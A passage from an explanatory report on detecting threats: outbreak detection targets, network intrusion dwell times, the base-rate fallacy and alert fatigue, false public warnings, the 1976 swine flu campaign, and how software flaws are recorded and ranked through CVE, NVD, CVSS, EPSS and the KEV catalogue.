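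| Place and period | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response completed in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, 2024–2025 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| South Sudan, 2013–2025 | 50% | 91% | 56% | 44% |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the countries. Officials in the five countries chose serious events that represented their main risks, while two-thirds of the Thai events were single cases. Missing dates probably also make the results look better than they were, since a badly managed outbreak is likely to be badly recorded too. The 50 percent for Thailand covers only the 827 events with complete dates. In South Sudan, officials had usable dates for nine of 25 outbreaks before they adopted the target and for all nine outbreaks that came afterwards. Better records may be the most useful result of the target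 there.

Results in the five-country study varied widely by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, but none of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever did. Health services took a median of 31 days to complete their response to those ten. Familiar diseases may cause less alarm than haemorrhagic fevers, and vaccination campaigns take time to organise.

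Detection in the five countries was most often late because health workers didn't suspect the disease, which accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles that officials named. Slow laboratory confirmation came second, with four. In Thailand the main cause was patients seeking care late, which accounted for 227 of 597 obstacles to detection. Patients also sought care late in South Sudan. Each country needs to know what delays detection there, because training nurses to recognise Lassa fever doesn't help patients who never come to the clinic.

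Later delays had other causes. Failures to report delayed notification in the five countries, as did weak coordination between health offices in Thailand and poor internet connections in South Sudan. A lack of money or supplies often slowed the response, though much less in Thailand than elsewhere.

Older research suggests that detection has become faster. Researchers who reviewed WHO's public outbreak reports found that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. Bochner and colleagues cite a study of 296 outbreaks in Africa that found further improvement between 2017 and 2019. These studies used different definitions, so their numbers can't be combined into one trend. WHO included the 7-1-7 target in its work programme in 2025, which should make later figures easier to compare. In April 2026, WHO still named disease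 detection among the areas where progress was harder.

### Intruders in computer networks

Unlike the viruses that cause disease, people who break into computers try to avoid detection. Security teams install sensors on laptops and servers to record which programs start, which files they change and which outside addresses they contact. Other sensors monitor the traffic between machines. Software then compares the records with known methods of attack and with each machine's normal behaviour.

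Some teams also set out decoys, often called honeypots, such as a server that no employee uses or a false password left in a file. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so any contact is a strong sign of an intruder. But a decoy can't reveal an intruder who never comes across it.

Even with these tools, many victims learn of a break-in from someone else. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent the year before. Outsiders told them in 34 percent, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14 percent. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim 44 percent of the time, because they have to make contact to demand a ransom.

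Relying on outsiders to report intrusions delays detection. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that intruders had been inside an organisation's systems for a median of 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm, compared with nine days when the organisation found them itself.

The median for all cases was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the rise to intruders getting better at hiding. Spies, and North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false identities, stayed for a median of 122 days. Mandiant's overall median was 416 days in 2011, but some of the improvement since then reflects the growth of ransomware rather than better detection. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, just as outbreak studies leave out outbreaks that ended unnoticed.

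Spies look for equipment that isn't monitored, such as the many routers and other devices at the edge of a network that can't run monitoring software. Intruders who installed a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on such equipment remained for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days, so by the time they found the program, they had often lost the evidence of how the intruder got in.

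Detecting an intrusion within days can be too slow when the attackers are ordinary criminals. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which then steals or locks the data. The median time between the break-in and the handoff was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat even minor alerts as urgent, which gives them far more alerts to investigate.

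## Telling real threats from false alarms

Most alerts that security teams investigate are false, even with excellent detection software, because real threats are far rarer than ordinary activity.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alerts

Four quantities describe how well an alarm works:

- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that set it off.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that set it off.
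- The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real.

The positive predictive value follows from the other three:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system scans a million items a day, of which 20 are real threats. Its sensitivity is 99 percent and its false positive rate is 0.1 percent. On an average day it catches 19.8 of the 20 threats. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless items, so only about 2 percent of its alerts are real.

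A false positive rate of 0.1 percent means the system is right about 99.9 percent of harmless items. But there are 50,000 harmless items for every real threat, so the system raises about 50 false alarms for each real threat. Many people overlook this ratio and expect a much better result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to software that looks for intruders and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance. For half the alerts in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about two in every 100,000 harmless items. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warns that the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

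False alerts also take up time that people need for real ones. If the team in the example can investigate only 200 alerts a day and picks them at random, it will find about four of the 20 threats. This lowers sensitivity from 99 percent for the software alone to about 19 percent for the software and team together. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) therefore uses the share of alerts left undecided as one measure of alert fatigue. In the example, that share is 80 percent.

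A second check helps a great deal. Suppose the team passes every alert through another test, which has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent and makes its mistakes independently of the first:

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless items | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| After the first check | 19.8 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| After the second check | 18.8 | 20 | 48% |

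The team now has about 39 alerts a day instead of 1,020. Nearly half of those 39 are real, and the two checks together still catch 94 percent of the threats.

The improvement depends on the checks being independent. If both rely on the same outdated list of suspicious addresses, the second may repeat half of the first one's false alerts. At least 500 false alerts would then pass both checks, and fewer than 4 percent of the alerts that passed would be real.

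A shared blind spot for real threats matters most when an organisation wants one check to catch what another misses. To do this, it must run the checks side by side and investigate anything that either flags. Two checks that each miss 30 percent of threats will both miss only 9 percent if their misses are independent, but the full 30 percent if they have the same blind spot. For example, repeating the standard Ebola test in Ituri in 2026 would not have found the virus that it had missed.

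### When an alert justifies action

How sure officials should be before they act depends on how large a loss a mistake would cause. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the loss from acting on a false alarm, and M the extra loss from failing to act on a real threat, compared with acting.

If officials act, their expected cost from a mistake is (1 − p) × F. If they do nothing, it is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

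p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose missing an outbreak would cost $2 million and sending an inspector would cost $2,000. The health ministry should send the inspector whenever the probability of a real outbreak is above about 0.1 percent. Closing the region's markets would cost $1 million, so the ministry should do that only if the probability is above 33 percent.

With the figures from the earlier example, an alert that has passed one check has a 2 percent chance of being real, which is easily enough to justify sending an inspector but far too low to justify closing markets. An alert that has passed both checks has a 48 percent chance of being real, which justifies both. A network should therefore raise many alerts that prompt minor responses early, when it knows little, and a few that prompt disruptive responses later. The health regulations broadly follow this pattern, since notifying WHO requires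 less evidence than declaring an emergency.

The formula treats each decision as final, but officials can often wait for more information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes detection useless. Waiting makes less sense against criminals who pass on their access within seconds.

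The formula also leaves out how one false alarm affects the next decision. If false alarms make people slower to respond, each one does more harm than wasting a visit, and F should be higher.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more and more of them as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had volunteers watch a hand that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

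Researchers have since found the same decline in many other tasks. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this work in *The vigilance decrement*. In Mackworth's experiments, the decline shrank or disappeared when volunteers received a telephone call, took a half-hour break or were told how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about why tired watchers miss signals. Some experiments suggest that they become worse at telling a signal from the background, and others that they become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. A manager's response should depend on the cause, because a reluctant watcher needs encouragement to report doubtful cases, while one who has stopped looking needs a break.

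Rarity also causes misses, even when people have no time limit. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as tumours, weapons or letters. Each comparison was between a task in which about half the images had a target and one in which few did. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of about 140 eligible results came with usable data.

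In the most realistic test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added scans in one session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed during normal work.

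The two conditions differed in setting as well as rarity, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought real patients depended on them, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their experiment with 60 people suggests that attention drifts when there is little to find.

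Caruso and colleagues also found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every answer whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirmed that no target was present. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, although the tasks and the kind of feedback differed. A security team that closes hundreds of cases as "false alarm" may still be teaching its analysts to expect more false alarms.

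### Alert fatigue in security centres and hospitals

In 2013 criminals broke into the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' credit card data. Target's new $1.6 million detection software recognised their malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Target's staff had also turned off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically.

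*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) uses the case to introduce a study of the people who handle such alarms. In a survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, the units that watch an organisation's computers for intruders. The interviewees said that most so-called false positives were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects something, such as an outdated program, that the organisation already knows about and has decided to accept.

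This may explain why an earlier study that interviewed 18 staff found that they did not consider false positives a serious problem. They may not have counted benign triggers as false. Both studies are small, and managers chose many of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed, so the interviews are better evidence of how analysts think than of how often alarms are wrong.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, or at least 2,600 per person. About 49 percent were benign triggers, at least 27 percent came from failed attacks, and 0.01 percent were connected to successful attacks.

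The centre lets researchers connect from all over the world, so it probably sees more noise than a company with a closed network. Despite their volume, its network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

Analysts are fairly good at sorting the alerts they do examine. In a 2026 field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, researchers showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 percent of the cases correctly but could seldom give a correct reason, which is a weakness when a colleague has to check the decision or learn from it.

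Hospitals have the same problem with monitors that track patients' heartbeat and breathing. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites estimates that 86 to 99.5 percent of these alarms are false and that each intensive care patient sets off 150 to 400 a day. At 300 a day per patient, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every two and a half minutes. Only 5 to 13 percent of alarms lead staff to do anything for the patient, according to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*.

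Hospital staff say that nuisance alarms lead them to disable, silence or ignore alarms. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* describes a survey of more than 1,300 American hospital workers in 2005 and 2006, in which 78 percent said that nuisance alarms reduced trust and led clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. A more recent survey, cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, found that 93 percent of nurses linked alarm fatigue to silencing or ignoring alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, according to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*. That figure doesn't show how many of the deaths resulted from alarm fatigue, since alarms can also break or be set wrongly.

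### False warnings and the public

Officials often worry that the public will ignore a real warning after too many false ones. Evidence from hospitals doesn't settle whether this happens, because a nurse hears hundreds of alarms a day, while most people receive only a few public warnings a year.

Weather warnings are a better guide, because forecasters issue enough of them for researchers to compare places. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues later found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

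But Trainor and colleagues also found that residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false had little to do with the real rate. If people don't know that their local warnings are unreliable, it is unclear why they would respond to them less. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. Officials had told people in South Carolina to leave, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The survey found that these false alarms had little influence on whether residents chose to leave.

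False warnings probably do reduce the public's response somewhat, but the evidence doesn't support the fear that one or two will make people stop listening. People can also easily see why a hurricane warning was sensible when the storm turns away at the last moment, whereas health officials seldom have anything so visible to point to when an epidemic doesn't arrive.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

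In February 1976 American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. One or two died, but the disease was otherwise mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. Searches in the surrounding towns found no further cases.

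*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives an inside account of what followed, as Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. They knew that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus and that, unusually, there was time to make a vaccine before the next influenza season. But they had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters. Once they did, they could not resume production for several months.

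A memo to the health secretary argued that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is the threshold argument that even a small probability justifies action if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, budgeted at $137 million.

Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but the pandemic never came. Among vaccinated people, doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 extra cases. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December, and in February a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

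The laboratories had been right about the virus, but the forecast that it would spread was a false alarm. Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than doing too little, and that the campaign cost very little compared with a pandemic. Even so, they call the decision to start vaccinating based on Fort Dix alone "worthy of serious question and debate".

The plan combined two decisions that needed different amounts of evidence. Making the vaccine was urgent and put nobody's health at risk. Injecting it exposed healthy people to side effects, and the government could have delayed the injections to see whether the virus appeared elsewhere. One adviser proposed stockpiling the vaccine instead of giving it.

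Officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate. The fear was reasonable, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only about a fifth of Americans. But by the autumn, months of surveillance had found no spread beyond Fort Dix, so a pandemic was less likely than it had seemed in March. The plan was hard to change by then, partly because it had become a presidential initiative, as Sencer and Millar admit.

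People who defend this kind of response often say, correctly, that a network with no false alarms must be missing threats. As long as the evidence is imperfect, the only way to avoid every false alarm is to wait until there is no doubt. Some false alarms are therefore acceptable, but that doesn't justify any particular one. A well-run network should expect many needless phone calls, a fair number of needless field visits and very few needless mass vaccinations.

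### Reducing false alarms without missing more threats

Checking signals in stages does the most to reduce the number of alerts. WHO's staff use this method to narrow more than 600,000 raw signals a week to a handful of verified events. However, each stage takes time and can discard a real threat.

A second reader is a common safeguard against missing targets because they are rare. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every breast scan, and a third decides when they disagree. Experiments conflict on whether a second reader reduces such misses. Two people with the same training and expectations are not independent checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which a target missed by one person was often missed by the other too.

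Security teams also merge duplicate alerts, which can save a lot of work, and sort the rest by severity. When an intruder took over one server at the Illinois centre in November 2021, the server's attempts to log in to other machines set off 1,069 alerts of a single type, which an analyst could have handled as one case. Severity levels help analysts decide what to read first. But the alarm at Target was already marked as high-risk, and severity levels work only if people trust them.

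Another common remedy is to add an exception to the detection software so that a known harmless activity no longer triggers an alert. Each exception makes sense when someone adds it, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions accumulate and persist, and an intruder whose behaviour matches an old exception will not trigger an alert.

Planted test signals are meant to change the watcher's expectations instead. Many countries require airport scanners to occasionally insert false images of weapons into scans of real bags and to notify the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, with no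 significant change in false alarms.

The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and when the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. A health agency that tests its staff only with simulated Ebola outbreaks may therefore not make them any better at noticing an unknown disease.

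Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planted targets with double reading, using letters and then simulated tumours. They kept the number of images per person about the same. With simulated tumours, planting targets led people to find more of them but also to raise more false alarms, so people had become more willing to report a target without getting clearly better at recognising one. The groups were small, but Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. In an earlier series of experiments, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increased both hits and false alarms.

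Planted signals can also help a team estimate how many threats it misses, and this use doesn't depend on these results. A team can work out from its records what share of its alerts were real, but not how many threats it missed. If it plants 50 realistic threats and finds 35, it can estimate its sensitivity at 70%, at least for threats of that kind. Drills do something similar for a whole organisation.

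Automated triage, in which software decides what happens to an alert, is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm. Since 2020 the Illinois centre's equipment has blocked the addresses behind some alerts without human approval, and staff can undo a wrong block. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most security centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because they don't trust the alarms.

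AI systems can go further by reading every alert and looking up the background an analyst would want. This could almost eliminate the backlog, so that real threats no longer go unread for lack of time. But the base rate limits AI as it does older software, and accuracy figures can be very misleading. In the example at the start, a tool that dismissed all 1,020 alerts would be right 98 percent of the time and miss every real threat. Buyers should ask how many real threats a tool dismisses, as well as how many alerts it removes.

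Training such tools on analysts' past decisions has risks. Yang and colleagues warn that failed attacks and benign triggers make it harder to separate malicious from harmless activity in the training data. A tool that learns from analysts may also copy their blind spots, which would make it a poor second check on them.

People can audit the tool by examining a random sample of the alerts it dismisses. Suppose the second check in the example is an AI system that dismisses about 980 false alerts and one real one each day. An analyst who reviews 50 of the dismissed alerts every day would find a real threat about once every 20 days. Over a year, that would be enough to measure the tool's error rate, but far too infrequent to stop most of the attacks it misses.

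## Recording and ranking software flaws

Security teams can merge duplicate alerts only if they can tell that the alerts describe the same software flaw. Suppose a hospital runs two scanners. One reports "remote code execution in a Java logging library" on 40 servers, and the other reports "JNDI injection" on 35. Without a shared name, the staff can't tell whether they have one problem or two. They may plan 75 repairs when only 40 servers need work, or repair the servers on the first list and wrongly assume that this also fixed the problem on the second.

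If two scanners attach the identifier CVE-2021-44228 to a flaw, software can merge their lists automatically. The maker's notice, the fix and any news of attacks can also refer to the flaw by that identifier. It contains only a year and a number, so it doesn't show how bad the flaw is.

### Log4Shell, from discovery to deadline

CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell, was a flaw in Log4j, free software that Java programs use to record events in a log. Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other products. If the text being logged contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j would contact an outside address given in the text and could run code from there. An attacker could take over a server by typing such an expression into any field that the server logged, such as a username.

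On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Apache, which can issue CVE identifiers for its own software, reserved one on 26 November. Someone published working attack code on 9 December, and Apache published the CVE record the next day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, later found traces of attacks from 1 December.

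The record then went to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NVD analysts "enrich" CVE records by adding a severity score, the type of weakness, links and a list of affected products in a format that scanners can read. Log4Shell scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Its product list grew to include equipment from Cisco, Siemens and other companies that had used Log4j.

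CISA added Log4Shell to its five-week-old Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 10 December as well. Federal agencies had until 24 December to apply the fix.

The first fix was incomplete, and Apache gave the remaining flaw its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046. Its score was 3.7 at first, because it seemed only to let attackers disrupt a server. Within days researchers showed that the flaw could also let them run code, and Apache raised the score to 9.0. A hospital that tracked "the Log4j flaw" might have installed the first fix and stopped there. With two identifiers, its staff could see that they had to update again.

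### Hundreds of numbering authorities

Apache is one of the CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that assign identifiers to flaws within an agreed area, usually their own products. There were more than 460 by September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. MITRE runs the programme with CISA funding. If no authority covers a product, someone who finds a flaw in it can go to an authority of last resort.

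The authorities follow common rules. Each record must name the affected product and versions, describe the flaw and link to a public source. Two flaws that programmers can fix separately should normally get separate identifiers. An authority can withdraw an identifier it assigned by mistake, and people who disagree with a decision can appeal.

This design gives the programme far more capacity than one office could have. VulnCheck's count for 2026 averages about 316 new flaws a day. Software makers also understand their own products better than outsiders do, and may know details they can't publish.

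Records are uneven when software makers record their own flaws. A company has an interest in describing its flaws as minor, although when government auditors looked into this, NIST gave them no evidence of biased scores. The authorities that assign identifiers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. The Linux kernel's developers, who became an authority in 2024, assign identifiers to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because it is hard to prove that a kernel bug is harmless. Other makers may assign them only to flaws for which they can describe an attack.

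The number of new CVE records is rising partly because more organisations can now file them. This does not affect the number of exploited flaws, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, shows the two figures side by side but does not divide one by the other.

In September 2026 CISA published a plan for improving CVE records. It suggests measuring how many records meet set criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. Mascellino (2026) points out in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that the plan sets no targets or deadlines for either measure.

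### Three ways to rank a flaw

No organisation can repair everything at once, so it needs an order. The oldest of the three common rankings is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how bad a flaw could be on a scale from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the scorer makes eight choices. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

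impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (the attacker can read data), integrity (the attacker can change it) and availability (the attacker can stop the system from working). A high loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0. The other four values are higher when the attack is easier. V is 0.85 if the attack works over the internet, K is 0.77 if it needs no special conditions, P is 0.85 if it needs no account, and U is 0.85 if no user has to click on anything.

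A flaw with the worst value for all of these has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, for a score of 9.8. If the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, P falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. The eighth choice is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. Log4Shell's damage can, which raised its score to 10.

Severity scores are calculated exactly, but from eight choices that require judgement. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes a test in which three specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them scoring each flaw. The two made identical choices for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12 percent. This measure is strict because a single difference counts as disagreement, even if the scores are close. Two people who agreed on each choice 77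 percent of the time, independently of the other choices, would also match completely on about 12 percent of flaws.

A larger problem is that none of the eight choices concerns whether anyone is likely to attack. Of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October 2026 release, the company rated 85 critical, and attackers were known to have used one (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Even if that flaw was among the 85, a team that ranked flaws by severity would have had 84 others at the top of its list.

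The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, addresses this gap. It is a statistical model, trained on records of past attacks, that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on facts about the flaw, such as who made the product and whether attack code is public. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

Low EPSS scores add up across many flaws. If a company has 500 unrepaired flaws with a score of 1 percent each, it should expect attackers to try to exploit about five of them somewhere in the world within a month. But EPSS doesn't estimate whether the company will be one of the targets, or how much damage an attack would do.

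The KEV catalogue contains flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and users can do something about it. The evidence is the strongest of the three, but it comes late because somebody has to be attacked first.

Suppose the hospital has three unrepaired flaws:

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
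| A, in an image archive | 9.8 | 0.3% | No |
| B, in website software | 7.5 | 62% | No |
| C, in a remote-access gateway | 6.1 | 18% | Yes |

CVSS ranks them A, B, C, while EPSS ranks them B, C, A. The catalogue puts C first and doesn't rank A against B. C can be in the catalogue despite its modest EPSS score if spies are using it quietly against a few targets, because the sensors behind EPSS would then detect little. Its low CVSS score is also realistic, since in the first week of September 2026 Zero Day Clock listed a Citrix flaw from 2023 with a score of 6.1 among those that attackers were trying to exploit.

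The hospital should probably start with C, since attacks on it are certain, and then repair B. Multiplying CVSS by EPSS to get a single ranking is hard to justify because a CVSS score doesn't measure an amount of damage. A flaw with a score of 8 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one with a score of 4.

The order should also depend on the hospital's own systems. If the archive is open to the internet and the gateway is switched off, A may be more urgent than C. CISA's June 2026 directive to federal agencies accounts for this with four criteria, listed by ExecutiveGov (2026): whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must apply the fix within three days and also look for signs of a break-in. They can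 defer low-risk repairs, sometimes until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

A flaw's absence from the KEV catalogue is weak evidence of safety. CISA added 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's own, broader catalogue had 1,363 for 2026 by the middle of that month.

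### The NVD backlog

All three rankings are of little use to a scanner that has no record of which products a flaw affects. NVD analysts usually supplied this information promptly until February 2024, when the contract for their work lapsed and the work almost stopped.

NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the contractor couldn't compete for the renewal, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor in January 2021. CISA had also paid about half of the NVD's budget in 2023, nearly $3.8 million, but didn't renew its support. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but didn't have a fully trained team until November.

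NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. To do that, its analysts would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month, but they have never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

The delays affected dangerous flaws too. The auditors looked at 226 flaws that entered the KEV catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 before NIST had analysed them. They considered one weekday a reasonable time for NIST to complete the analysis, and it took longer for 34 percent of the flaws. NIST says it always gave these flaws priority and that none remained in the backlog by April 2026. The auditors' finding and NIST's account can both be true, but late records make it harder for agencies to repair flaws within the two weeks they are given.

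NIST accepted all of the auditors' recommendations but objected to the report. Its lawyers argued that the auditors had ignored the agency's legal duties, including a duty to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. The auditors replied that the law doesn't require NIST to use CVSS or to calculate a score for every flaw.

By then NIST had stopped trying to enrich every flaw. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would still list every flaw but enrich only some. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the three priority groups: flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical.

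NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had supplied one. It moved the backlogged flaws from before March 2026 out of the queue and into a category called "Not Scheduled". Their records will stay incomplete unless someone emails NIST to ask for the missing details and NIST has time to add them.

Choosing priorities was sensible because NIST couldn't have kept up anyway. Another 42,000 enriched records would cover only about 42 percent of the flaws VulnCheck had counted by mid-November. But the new policy shifts work to users whose software isn't on the government's list. A flaw in a specialised hospital system may get no product data from NIST until attackers have used it, and by then the hospital's scanner may have missed it for months.

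In August, NIST asked the public how it should rebuild the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with more automation and AI. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the request had 30 questions and was open until 13 October.

### Flaws found by AI

About 18,000 new CVE records appeared in 2020, less than a fifth of the 2026 count. The 2026 count passed forecasts within weeks. In mid-September, when the count for the year was just over 67,000, one forecast put the 2026 total at 96,000. VulnCheck's count passed that figure less than two months later. More than 500 records a day appeared in those weeks, roughly double the average for the first part of the year.

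AI has changed the number of reports and has both lowered and raised their quality. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes an early wave of confident, polite reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. On 1 February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports. Good reports then began to arrive in large numbers, and few reports were invented.

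These better reports take more of his time. A volunteer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but needs hours or days to decide whether a real bug is also a security flaw. Many of the bugs aren't security flaws, since AI tools are better at finding mistakes than at judging whether an attacker could use them. Several people also run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaw. If nobody notices the duplication, the flaw could get two identifiers, which is the confusion that CVE was meant to prevent.

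Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed in public, where more people can help assess them. Cornelißen notes that more than 90 percent of curl's reports in recent years fell into those two categories.

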